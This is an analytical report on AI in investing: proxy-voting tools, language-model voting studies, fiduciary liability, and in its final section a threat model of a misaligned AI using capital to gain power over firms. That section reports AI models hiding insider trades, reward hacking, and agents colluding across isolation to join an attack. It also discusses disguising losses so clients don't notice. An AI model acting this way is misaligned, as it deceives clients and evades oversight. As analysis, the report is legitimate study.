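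JPMorgan broke with proxy advisers more gradually than the headlines suggested. It had already said it would stop using their voting recommendations and rely on its own stewardship team, the staff who handle voting and talks with companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Romanek's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*. The new tool also replaced the advisers' data collection and vote management.

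According to The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, people still write JPMorgan's voting guidelines, and portfolio managers use data from Proxy IQ to guide their votes. By that description, Proxy IQ is at level 2. JPMorgan has said little publicly about how often managers reject a recommendation or what happens when a manager does not respond. If the recommendation stands when a manager does not respond, the votes that no one reviews are at level 3 or 4.

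The workload makes this likely for at least some votes. A portfolio manager with shares in 200 US companies, each with ten items on the ballot, has to make 2,000 decisions, mostly in spring. At five minutes each, they would take more than four weeks of full-time work.

Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) argues that AI moves judgement into the model's design, the weights given to different factors and the rules for overriding the model, where it is less visible to outsiders. Suppose an asset manager's tool scores pay packages out of 100 and opposes those below 50. Raising the threshold to 60 could change the manager's votes at hundreds of companies while its published guidelines stay the same.

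Torrenzano puts the client assets of JPMorgan's asset-management arm at more than $7 trillion, and ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* gives over $4.5 trillion under management. Both figures are much larger than the value of the shares Proxy IQ covers, because they include bonds, which carry no votes at annual meetings, and foreign shares.

### The executive order and the industry's response

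President Trump signed an executive order on proxy advisers on 11 December 2025, four weeks before JPMorgan's announcement. In it, he accused ISS and Glass Lewis of advancing "radical politically-motivated agendas". The order directed the SEC to consider revising or rescinding the rules on proxy voting, and federal officials to review state antitrust investigations of the advisers. *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors* (Adams, 2026) reports that it also allows the Secretary of Labor to consider classing the advisers as fiduciaries when they advise private pension plans.

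The order instructs agencies but does not itself change the rules. A federal appeals court has also limited the SEC's power to regulate advisers through its proxy rules, as Rourke Reed (2026) notes in *JPMorgan's Split With Proxy Advisers*.

Before the order, Glass Lewis had already decided to stop giving all clients the same recommendation, because American and European investors increasingly disagree on issues such as sustainability. It will retire its standard voting policies in 2027 and move clients to customised ones, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Preview*. ISS now judges shareholder proposals on climate, diversity, human rights and political donations case by case, instead of generally supporting them. Teneo's figures suggest that the order was not the main cause, because most of the fall in ISS's support for social proposals came before it. ISS supported 46%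 of them in 2024, 15% in 2025 and 13% in 2026.

Wells Fargo also adopted an AI-enabled voting tool. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, split their stewardship teams, so each firm's teams could vote differently over time. They are also expanding "voting choice", which lets clients pick the policy used to vote their shares. But only 8% of BlackRock's funds offered this to investors in January 2026, according to Torrenzano.

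### Did votes shift towards management in 2026?

*2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) describes highly favourable results for companies in votes on directors, pay and shareholder proposals, and *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Lapore, 2026) reports higher support for executive pay. However, Randall reports that average support for shareholder proposals also rose, to its highest level in recent years.

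Both can be true because the mix of proposals changed. The SEC stopped ruling on most companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot, and the number of proposals fell. Suppose shareholders vote one year on 100 social proposals with 15% support each and 100 governance proposals with 35% each. If half of the social proposals disappear the next year, average support rises from 25% to 28.3%, even though no investor votes differently.

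Analysts disagree about whether the advisers lost influence. The two main studies measure the gap in average support between pay votes where an adviser backed the company and those where it did not. Jones, Vanbastelaer and Grantz (2026), in *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress*, found that this gap shrank at S&P 500 companies from 29.9 points in 2021 to 22.6 in 2026. Teneo's figures for ISS fell from 33 points in 2023 to 26 in 2025, then rose to 28. Both studies show a decline since the early 2020s, and Teneo's small rebound is based on the roughly 40 companies whose pay ISS opposed.

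The gap also exaggerates ISS's influence, since ISS tends to oppose pay that many investors would dislike anyway. Share plans, which companies use to pay staff in stock, give a cleaner test of that influence. ISS has opposed a growing percentage of these plans in recent years, but Jones and colleagues found that the votes hardly changed.

None of this isolates the effect of AI tools. Suppose JPMorgan held 2% of every company, which would be 2.5% of the votes cast at 80% turnout. If Proxy IQ switched one in ten of JPMorgan's votes from against to for, average support would rise by 0.25 points, too little to notice in the totals. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare JPMorgan's votes before and after the change with those of similar managers.

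### Language models with a ballot

Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, tested whether a language model could replace a proxy adviser. They gave Llama 3.3, Meta's open-weight model, 5,185 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021. The model read each proposal, the sponsor's argument and the board's reply, and answered "For" or "Against". In other runs it also read ISS's published guideline on the topic, available for 4,566 of the proposals. They repeated the test with Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

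| Model and instructions | Matches with ISS |
|---|---|
| Llama, no guideline | 72% |
| Llama, ISS guideline | 75% |
| Llama, told to apply only the guideline | 76% |
| Llama, guideline and the role of a fund manager | 72% |
| Qwen3, no guideline | 32% |
| Qwen3, ISS guideline | 66% |

The matches are less impressive than they look because ISS backed 74% of the proposals, so a program that always answered "For" would have matched it that often. ISS opposed most of the proposals that had no guideline, so among those that had one, the program would have matched it at least 77% of the time, more often than Llama did. Without a guideline, Llama backed 87% of proposals and agreed with only about a fifth of ISS's negative recommendations.

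Llama's answers were still somewhat related to investor support. Among proposals that ISS backed, those Llama also backed received 40% support on average, compared with 34% for those it opposed.

Given the same documents but no guideline, Llama and Qwen3 have match rates 40 points apart, so they must have given opposite answers on at least 40% of the proposals. With the guideline, that minimum falls to 9%. If a manager gives its model no written policy, the choice of model could determine many of the manager's votes.

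Changing the instructions moved Llama's rate of matching ISS by only a few points, but many individual votes may still have changed. Two prompts that each match ISS 75% of the time could disagree with each other on up to half of the proposals.

Lee and Souther switched off random sampling, so Llama gave the same answer each time it received the same prompt. Ordinary chatbots are less consistent. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in the contested board elections of 2023–2025. When the researchers repeated identical questions at different times and places, a given chatbot's vote changed at least once in 38% of the contests.

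The chatbots sided with management 37% of the time on average, ranging from 23% for Gemini to 41% for Perplexity. ISS had done so in 56% of contests, and management won 59%. But more than half of the chatbots' answers cited ISS's or Glass Lewis's recommendation as a deciding factor, so the chatbots were not independent of the advisers they might replace. Employees of Kekst CNC, a communications firm whose potential clients include companies worried about chatbots, wrote the study.

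*I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a post on the newsletter freesystems, describes a political scientist's attempt to build a version of Proxy IQ. With one prompt, a Claude model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 proposals, but small changes to the wording shifted the rate noticeably. He chose that prompt after seeing how closely the model's votes matched ISS's, so the 90% is partly a result of that choice. Adding text to a proposal could sometimes reverse the model's vote, though the version that followed ISS's principles was harder to sway than one without them.

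A manager could catch some of this inconsistency by asking the model the same question five times and sending any split result to a person. The five answers will be split in 67% of cases if the model answers "For" 80% of the time, and in 5% of cases if it does so 99% of the time. The check would not detect consistent bias.

Developers can also give models a goal other than agreement with ISS. In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) trained machine-learning models, not chatbots, to predict how a company's share price would react over three days if a proposal passed and if it failed. The system recommended whichever outcome had the higher forecast. In tests on close votes, returns were about one percentage point higher when shareholders' decisions matched its recommendations. Its forecasts implied that shareholders support management's proposals too often, but it also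 opposed environmental and social proposals more than ISS did. Llama backed most shareholder proposals, many of them on those subjects. The people who set up the two systems had chosen different goals for them.

### Many tools, few models

In-house tools could disperse voting power. Suppose ten managers each cast 2% of the votes at a company and all follow one adviser, which is equally likely to back or oppose a proposal. Their 20% moves as a block, so support varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each manager instead decides independently, with the same odds, the standard deviation is 3.2 points. Rourke Reed expects more varied results if other managers follow JPMorgan's example, and Jones and colleagues think large managers' own policies have already diluted the advisers' influence.

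Estin and colleagues expect a new concentration of influence over how shares are voted. Few small managers can afford their own tool, so many will use the same public chatbots. Even custom tools will probably run on a few underlying models, as at pension funds that share a supplier. Freesystems describes a hypothetical case in which three systems control 80% of proxy votes. Companies and activists would then study those systems and write proposals to suit them, much as founders write pitches for venture firms' screening software.

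Torrenzano objects that JPMorgan may have made itself a new gatekeeper. The change did move influence from the advisers to JPMorgan, but it gave JPMorgan no more votes, because the bank already had the right to vote its clients' shares.

Lee and Souther's results suggest that whether managers sharing a model vote alike depends on how specific their policies are. A shared guideline made two very different models vote much more alike, so managers that share a model but write their own detailed policies could still vote differently. Vague policies leave more to the model. By 2021, nearly 45% of ISS's guidelines on shareholder proposals called for a case-by-case decision, up from about 15% in 2010, and Llama matched ISS least often on these. BlackRock's 2026 guidelines are also less definite, replacing "we may vote against" with "we may not support". Shared models would probably have the most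 influence over small managers and individuals who ask a chatbot how to vote without giving it any policy.

A shared bias would also be harder to challenge than an adviser's mistake. When ISS recommends a vote against a company's directors, the company can publish a reply before the meeting. If three managers who each held 7% of its shares privately used the same biased model, the company might see only the result. US funds publish their votes once a year, so outsiders would usually find the pattern only after the meetings.

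## Fiduciary duty and liability when an algorithm invests

An asset manager that votes or invests through a model still owes its clients a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty in their interest. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, a firm or a person remains responsible at every level of delegation. But clients may find it much harder to prove a breach when a model made the decision, because much of the evidence is inside software they cannot inspect.

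### Care and loyalty

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides an adviser's fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires the adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, seek the best execution of trades and monitor the portfolio for as long as the client pays for monitoring. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to remove conflicts of interest, including those that influence the adviser unconsciously, or disclose them fully enough for the client to consent.

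If the manager of the $100 million fund never tested the formula that sets its position sizes, she would have breached her duty of care. She would have breached her duty of loyalty if she raised a company's weight because its owner paid her, even if the shares then rose.

A program cannot owe fiduciary duties because it is not a legal person. It cannot sign a contract, pay damages or lose a licence. Developers can train it to pursue the client's goals, but if it departs from those goals, only the people and firms that built, chose or ran it can compensate the client.

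Software has no state of mind for a court to examine. In 2017 a program run by B2C2, a trading firm, sold cryptocurrency on the exchange Quoine at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that B2C2 must have known they were a mistake. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract. The court's reasoning covered programs that always give the same output for the same input, so it does not settle whose knowledge counts when a model learns its own rules.

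### The US rules

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers both hedge fund managers and robo-advisers. In February 2017, SEC staff issued guidance for robo-advisers on disclosure, suitability and compliance programmes (Morgan Lewis, *SEC weighs in on robo-advisers' disclosure, suitability and compliance obligations*, 2017). The staff told firms to explain how their algorithms recommend portfolios and to consider whether their questionnaires asked for enough information (InvestmentNews, *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance*, 2017). The SEC's 2019 interpretation confirmed that automated advisers owe the same fiduciary duty as other advisers.

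The SEC can enforce one of the Act's main provisions by proving negligence, though another requires intent. It can therefore bring a case over a badly run model without showing that anyone meant to harm clients.

Clients cannot waive the fiduciary duty, but they can agree to a narrower service. A manager hired to run a bond portfolio within set limits, for example, owes less than one who looks after a retiree's savings. The SEC considers a clause stating that the adviser is not a fiduciary inconsistent with the Act, even when the client is sophisticated. Bridgewater's warning that its AI will inevitably make errors can inform a client's consent, but it does not excuse careless testing.

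Clients have weaker remedies than the SEC under the Investment Advisers Act. The Supreme Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that clients cannot sue for damages under the Act's fiduciary provisions, but can ask a court to cancel the advisory contract and return their fees. A client who wants to recover investment losses has to rely on contract law, state law or the SEC.

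The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which covers most private-sector pension plans in the US, requires those who run a plan to act as a prudent person familiar with such matters would, and only in the members' interest. Fiduciaries who breach these duties are personally liable, and members can sue them to restore losses. Trustees who hire an investment manager are generally not liable for that manager's decisions, but they have to choose and monitor the manager carefully. A trustee who accepts an AI tool's ratings of managers without reading them can therefore be challenged over her own conduct.

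US appeals courts have disagreed about who must prove that a breach of ERISA caused a loss. In *Brotherston v. Putnam* (2018), one court held that once plan members show a breach and a related loss, the fiduciary must prove that the breach did not cause the loss. Other courts leave the burden of proving causation on the members. Who bears that burden could decide a case involving an opaque model.

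### The withdrawn rule and the guidance of 2026

In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive data analytics and AI with investors. The rules were meant to stop firms from using such technology to steer investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that put their own interests first, not just disclose it.

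An adviser's program might learn that savers who get a message every morning trade more and pay the firm more. Under existing law, the adviser can sometimes address this conflict of interest by disclosing it, if the savers understand and consent and the advice still serves them. A rule the SEC proposed in 2023 would have required the firm to change the program. Industry critics objected that the rule's definition of the covered technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet.

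The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others. According to its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), it does not intend to finalise any of them and would have to issue a new proposal to pursue one again. Examiners are likely to focus instead on the duty of care, asking whether an adviser understood, tested and supervised its tool, according to Mondaq's *Risk #3*.

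No replacement followed in 2026. In a February speech, Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, previewed no new rules but invited firms to propose changes (Tunstall, 2026, *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue*). In October he told advisers not to wait for regulators, because guidance might be "too limited and too late" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*).

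The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2027 now call AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, but the legal standards have not changed, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). Examiners will check whether firms describe their AI accurately, whether controls match what investors were told, and whether algorithms give advice that fits each investor. They will also review firms' policies for monitoring AI in trading, according to Legal 500's *SEC Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities For Investment Advisers* (2026). Staff documents of this kind have "no legal force or effect", according to the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities*, so they indicate what examiners will ask for but create no new duty.

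The SEC issued a release on proxy voting on 2 December 2026. It restates the duties of care and loyalty and confirms that managers of passive funds may agree with clients not to vote or to copy how other shareholders vote, according to National Law Review's *SEC Supplements Proxy Voting Guidance for Investment Advisers* (2026).

### The European Union and Britain

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms to act honestly, fairly and professionally in their clients' best interests. Under Article 54 of a 2017 regulation that supplements it, a firm that gives advice or manages portfolios through an automated system remains fully responsible for checking that the investments suit the client.

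ESMA applied the EU's MiFID II rules to AI in a public statement in May 2024. It said that firms' management bodies are responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, including when staff use public chatbots without their managers' knowledge. It also asked firms to record how they use AI, including the data, the algorithms and later changes to them. MiFID II leaves compensation largely to national law, so a client's chance of recovering a loss varies by country.

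Britain kept most of these rules after leaving the EU. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime also gives each senior manager at a financial firm defined responsibilities, and the FCA can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Since July 2023 the Consumer Duty has required firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. Private individuals can sue over breaches of many FCA rules, but not of the Consumer Duty. The FCA has said it does not plan special rules for AI.

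English courts use "fiduciary duty" more narrowly than the SEC does, mainly to mean loyalty. A manager's duty of care comes from contract and negligence law, so a client who sues in London over the manager's carelessness with a model would normally claim negligence or breach of contract.

### Tyndaris, VWM and false claims about AI

The best-known lawsuit over an AI-run account never reached a judgment. In 2017 Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong businessman, agreed through his company VWM to let the asset manager Tyndaris trade for him with a program called K1. The program scanned news and social media to forecast US share-index futures, then sent orders to a broker. Press reports put the account at $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was Li's own money and the rest borrowed. In February 2018 it lost more than $20 million in one day. If the account was at its full size, the loss was more than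 0.8% of the total and more than 8% of Li's own money.

Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied this and said it had never guaranteed a profit. The parties settled before trial.

The form of VWM's claim matters more than its outcome. VWM complained about what people had told Li, so it did not need to show why K1 made any particular trade. In English law, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 also helps a client who argues this way. Once the client proves that a false statement led it into the contract and caused a loss, the seller has to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A seller that did not understand its own model would struggle to prove this.

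The SEC's first cases over false claims of AI use, in March 2024, also depended on statements by people. Delphia had told clients that its machine-learning models used their data to help choose investments, but it did not have that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. To prove such a case, the regulator compares a firm's advertising with its software, which is much easier than judging whether the software invests well.

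The SEC's 2025 order against Two Sigma, which included a $90 million penalty, was also a settlement, so judges have had little chance to decide how much testing and supervision a firm owes clients when its models invest their money.

### Three hypothetical cases

Each case below involves the $100 million fund. The answers follow US principles and would be similar in Europe, though the claims have different names there.

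| Case | Who is liable | What the client must prove | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound model loses money | Probably nobody | That the firm skipped a test, broke a limit or chose an unsuitable strategy, and that this caused the loss | Tests from before launch, the mandate, risk reports |
| Nobody at the firm can explain the model | The firm, if its ignorance was careless | That a careful firm would have acted differently, and how much that would have saved | Validation reports, rules for stopping the model, stored inputs and outputs |
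| The model favours its supplier | The firm if it knew, shared the benefit or should have found out; perhaps the supplier | That the bias existed, and that the firm had a conflict or failed to check | The licence contract, the supplier's investments, bias tests, version history |

A loss is weak evidence that a firm built its investment model carelessly. Suppose a sound model earns 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15%. It will lose money in about 34% of years. A carelessly built model that earns nothing on average, with the same standard deviation, will lose money in half of them. If one firm in five is careless, a losing year raises the probability that a given firm is careless from 20% to 27%. Four losing years in a row would raise it to 53%, barely above the "more likely than not" standard of a civil court.

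Courts and regulators ask what the firm knew and did when it made its decisions. If the firm tested the model, stayed within the mandate and reviewed losses as they occurred, the client should lose the case, because he accepted the risk of a bad year when he invested. A backtest log that includes failed versions of the model would help the firm, and the lack of one would help the client.

The SEC's interpretation requires an adviser to reasonably believe that its advice serves the client, and to investigate enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. According to a Mondaq article, staff do not need to study computer science, but they should know what information a tool uses, what its limits are and how to tell when it is failing. By that standard, a firm could use a neural network that nobody can explain if it had tested the network under many conditions and decided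 in advance when to switch it off. A firm that bought the model for its past returns and knew nothing else about it would probably breach its duty, even if the model made money.

If the breach is that the firm used a model it didn't understand, it may be easy to prove, because the client's lawyer can ask the portfolio manager what the model does. Causation is harder to prove. Suppose the fund loses $12 million while similar funds lose $4 million on the same amount invested. The client can claim the $8 million difference, but must persuade the court that a firm that understood the model would have stopped it or never bought it. The firm may reply that careful firms used the same model and lost as much.

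An AI agent's answers vary from run to run, so an expert who reruns it two years later may not reproduce the disputed trade. The firm would have to store the agent's inputs, model version and orders. The agent's own written explanation would be weaker evidence than these records.

**A model biased towards its supplier's investments.** Suppose the fund licenses its model from a company that has invested in 20 of the 100 companies in the index, and this supplier adds 0.1 to the signal for each of the 20. Under the fund's formula, that raises each of their weights by 0.05% of the fund, or 1% in total, which moves $1 million from the other 80 companies into those 20.

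A model's supplier might steer $1 million of a fund's money into companies the supplier part-owns. If those shares return two percentage points less a year than the alternatives, the fund loses $20,000 a year, which is too little to pay for a lawsuit and gives the fund little reason to investigate. If 200 such funds use the model, they lose $4 million a year between them, and the supplier has steered $200 million into companies it part-owns.

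The bias is also hard to detect from outside. The average signal of 20 companies varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√20, or 0.22, so it would take about 20 months of independent monthly signals for a shift of 0.1 to reach two standard errors. Someone with access to the model could find the gap on the first day by feeding it the same data under two company names, if the bias depends on the name.

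If the fund's manager knew about the bias and got a cheaper licence in return, she breached her duty of loyalty. Schwab had a similar conflict, because it had an interest in the cash its robo-adviser held. If she did not know, the client has to argue that a careful manager would have asked about the supplier's investments and tested for favouritism. The withdrawn 2023 proposal would not have closed this gap, because it covered the interests of advisers, brokers and their staff but not the separate interests of a supplier.

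The supplier's contract is with the manager and may cap the supplier's liability. A client could try to show that the supplier is itself an investment adviser. Daly (2025), in *Remarks To The American Bar Association*, left open the related question of whether liability for bad advice from an AI agent falls on the adviser, the developer or a third-party platform. The 2025 executive order on proxy advisers points to one possible answer, which is to treat such suppliers as fiduciaries.

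### Agents without an adviser

All three cases involve a firm that has agreed to manage the client's money, but Robinhood and Public leave customers to judge the strategies of their own trading agents. If the law allows that, a saver whose agent makes a foolish trade may have no fiduciary to sue. She could still claim that the broker broke its contract or misled her about the product.

The brokers' position may not hold in every case. US law exempts publishers who give everyone the same advice, such as investment newsletters. Picking shares to suit one customer's goals, as an agent does, looks more like personal advice, although the customer writes the agent's instructions and the company behind the model sells it for many other purposes. Daly also asked when an AI agent would need to register with the SEC. In 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed the SEC's chairman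 for the agency's view of trading agents at retail brokers, including the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

### Do the existing duties suffice?

Daly thinks firms can manage the liability. He pointed out that the industry had already dealt with concerns about quantitative models through standard disclosures and compliance practices, according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). The enforcement record gives his view some support, because the SEC brought its cases against Schwab, Two Sigma and Delphia without having to explain how any model reached a decision. The firms' own data, documents and statements were enough. Opacity can even count against a firm if nobody there can explain why it trusted the model.

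Wolk (2026), in *How To Reconcile AI Opacity And Advisers' Fiduciary Duties*, objects that lawmakers and regulators wrote the standards assuming that human judgement drove every recommendation. In the SEC's three cases, people had chosen a cash level, ignored a known weakness or written an advertisement. A model that has learned to favour its supplier's investments might leave no similar evidence of a human decision. The successful cases are also weak evidence about this danger, because they exclude any breach that opacity has hidden.

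The records that would expose such a breach may not exist. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI. Daly has said that the SEC's record-keeping rule for advisers reflects a "paper-based mindset". The SEC plans to amend the rule as part of an agenda that labels every item for investment managers "deregulatory", according to National Law Review's *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026). The amended rule could help clients by requiring firms to keep model versions and agents' inputs, or it could reduce what firms have to store.

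The SEC is also bringing fewer cases. It took 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, both down from the year before, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency's leaders say they do not measure success by such totals. But clients cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act, so fewer SEC cases leave more of them dependent on contract and state law.

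Existing duties identify someone to hold responsible in most of these situations. Proof is harder, especially when a client has to show what an opaque model did and what a careful firm would have done instead. Lawmakers could shift part of the burden of proof to the firm, which has the model and the logs, as English misrepresentation law and some US pension rulings already do. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a similar change, a directive that would have let courts presume in some cases that a fault involving AI had caused the harm, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

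## Whether control of capital would give a misaligned AI power over firms

Proof of a breach comes too late if a misaligned AI has already used its clients' money to gain a hold over companies. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. AI systems come to direct a large amount of capital at levels 3 and 4, where nobody approves individual decisions.
2. One such system, or many copies of it, pursues its own ends without anybody noticing.
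3. Directing capital changes what firms do.
4. Clients, rivals and regulators do not withdraw the capital first.

The four premises depend on each other, because clients cannot react to something they haven't noticed. If the premises were independent and each had an even chance of being true, all four would hold one time in 16. If clients instead leave their capital in place 90% of the time once the other three hold, the chance rises to about one in nine. These probabilities are invented, but an AI that can hide its aims would make two of the premises more likely at once.

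### Capital that gives influence

Systematic funds already hold at least $0.4 trillion, mostly at level 3. Most of them follow rules that people wrote or formulas with a few fitted parameters, and a trend-following rule has no goals of its own. The funds and accounts known to be led by a more complex learned model or an AI agent are far smaller. Bridgewater's AIA fund, the EU's AI-driven public funds, Robinhood's agentic accounts and Abundance together hold roughly $5.5 billion, although some firms publish nothing.

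An AI's power over firms would depend on the kind of capital it controlled as well as the amount. Software has the most freedom in trading, which gives the least control over companies. A futures contract on wheat or a share index, for example, carries no vote and gives no company any money. In venture capital and buyouts, where a single investment can create a firm or take it over, people still make nearly all the final decisions. Shareholder voting falls between the two, since asset managers hold enormous numbers of votes and their staff have little time for each one.

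### What an AI's own ends might be

AI models in simulations have traded on inside tips and hidden it. At Two Sigma, altered models ran for 21 months. Neither case involved software acting to gain power over companies. Most known misbehaviour by AI systems has a narrower aim, such as a high score on a test.

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models this narrow kind of misalignment in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). The AI agent in his model values its firm's profit but also a "proxy score", which it can raise by passing tests without doing the work they were meant to measure. If useful work is profitable enough, the agent spends all its computing capacity on that work rather than on raising the score, and its owner sees nothing wrong.

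An AI agent with a narrow goal can still break into other people's systems. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

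That is good evidence that copies of a model can act together against their developer's wishes and go unnoticed for days, but it is weaker evidence about investing. A fund's agents might inflate their own performance figures for years, which would cost clients money but give nobody power over a company. The argument applies only to an AI whose goals depend on what companies do.

### Selling shares

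Suppose an AI wants a company to close a factory and sells its shares in the company in protest. The company loses no money, because another investor buys them. The sale can hurt the company only by lowering the share price. At a lower price, buyers expect a higher return from the same profits. That expected return is the company's cost of capital, and a project is worth doing only if it is expected to return more.

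Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated this effect for investors who refuse to hold "dirty" companies. Their formula needs three numbers: the share of capital that refuses (g), the targeted companies' share of the market (d), and the correlation between the returns of the targeted companies and the rest (c). A simplified version, for two groups of equally volatile shares, is

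rise in cost of capital ≈ 2 × risk premium × (1 − c) × d × g / (1 − g)

The last two terms give the extra shares that everyone else has to hold. The factor (1 − c) reflects how poorly the two groups substitute for each other. If the groups move almost together, investors need only a small incentive to swap one for the other.

Berk and van Binsbergen put g at just under 2% and d at about a quarter, and found the correlation to be very high. With a correlation of 0.93 and a risk premium of 6%, which are assumptions made here, the formula gives

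2 × 6% × 0.07 × 0.25 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.0043%

or 0.43 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Their own estimate is 0.44. A company that raised $1 billion would have to earn another $44,000 a year, which would hardly change its plans. They conclude that the refusing investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

Selling the shares of a single company would give a misaligned AI little power over it. Suppose AI-run funds own 2% of every company and sell their stake in one that makes up 1% of the market. Other investors now hold 1.02% of their money in it instead of 1%. If the company's own risk, excluding market risk, has a standard deviation of 30% a year, and investors have a risk aversion of 2.3, the return they demand rises by 2.3 × 0.09 × 0.0002, or about 0.4 basis points.

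This assumes that everybody else is willing to buy. Index funds are not, because they hold each company in proportion to its size, whatever its price. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which only active investors buy the shares that green investors sell. In the model, green investors hold 5% to 15% of the market and drop the 50 most polluting of 500 companies over ten years. Passive investors make up 50% to 90% of the remaining investors.

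The most polluting companies' cost of capital rises by one or two basis points when there are few green investors and many active ones, much as Berk and van Binsbergen would expect. With many green investors and few active ones, it rises by 18 to 24 basis points, and these companies' shares fall by 2.8% to 6.3%. If green investors reach 30% of the market, the rise is 41 to 49 basis points. A rise of 24 basis points adds $2.4 million a year to the cost of $1 billion in capital, which is still modest for most companies.

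Some empirical studies that Cheng and colleagues survey find much larger effects. One estimated that alcohol, tobacco and gaming shares returned an extra 2.5 percentage points a year. But part of such a premium may compensate investors for risk, and in Cheng and colleagues' own model the risk of new climate policy can matter more than investors selling their shares.

An AI would also need to control capital on the scale that green investors do. The world's listed shares are worth well over $100 trillion, so 15% of them is more than $15 trillion, nearly three times the assets of all hedge funds.

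### New money and loans

Berk and van Binsbergen expect new finance to have a much larger effect, but only when it funds a project that nobody else would, since that project would not otherwise exist. Refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little, because other investors will step in.

A misaligned AI that controlled capital could cheaply fund projects that profit-seeking investors would reject. Suppose a project costs $100 million but is worth only $90 million to such investors, so none of them will fund it. An AI that wanted the project anyway, perhaps because the company would build something useful to the AI, could fund it at a loss of $10 million. A $5 billion fund earning 30% a year would make that back in less than three days. The loss would look like one of the many poor investments that venture funds make every year.

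Lenders have a different kind of power over firms. Loan agreements often contain covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will run its finances. Suppose a company owes $400 million and has promised to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings. If earnings fall from $110 million to $95 million, the ratio rises from 3.6 to 4.2, and the lender can demand its money back. The lender will often agree to wait in return for a higher interest rate, the sale of a division or a limit on spending. The same $400 million would buy only 4% of the shares in a company worth $10 billion.

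This power lasts only while the borrower is in trouble. A healthy company that dislikes a lender's terms can borrow elsewhere, unless its other potential lenders all use the same credit model. In that case, a single mistaken or deliberately unfair score could cut the company off from all of them at once, as a shared screening tool can with start-ups.

### Votes

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare selling shares with voting them. In their model, each company can avoid harming the public by paying for a cleaner technology, and some investors care a little about other people's welfare.

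Suppose a cleaner technology would cost a $10 billion company $50 million and save the public $80 million. A shareholder with $1 million of the shares would lose $5,000. If she gives other people's welfare a weight of only 1%, the net benefit of $30 million counts for $300,000 in her decision, so she votes for the change. Broccardo and colleagues show that if most investors care even slightly about others, voting gives the best result for society. Selling shares gives that result only if everybody cares a great deal, because selfish investors buy what the others sell. If most investors are entirely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling works better.

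The same arithmetic applies to an AI with less benign goals. If a fund held 0.1% of the company and the AI voted for a measure that cost the company $50 million, the fund would lose only $50,000. Clients would not notice a loss that small in their returns, so the AI could use its votes to pursue its goals at almost no cost. But everybody else can vote for their own goals at just as little cost, and in the model the majority decides, so an AI without a majority could not settle the outcome alone.

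Disclosure rules make it harder to build a controlling stake. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must file a public report within five business days that states the purpose of the purchase. Investors who do not aim to influence control can file a shorter form. Britain sets its threshold at 3%.

An investor who stays just under 5% can decide only very close votes.

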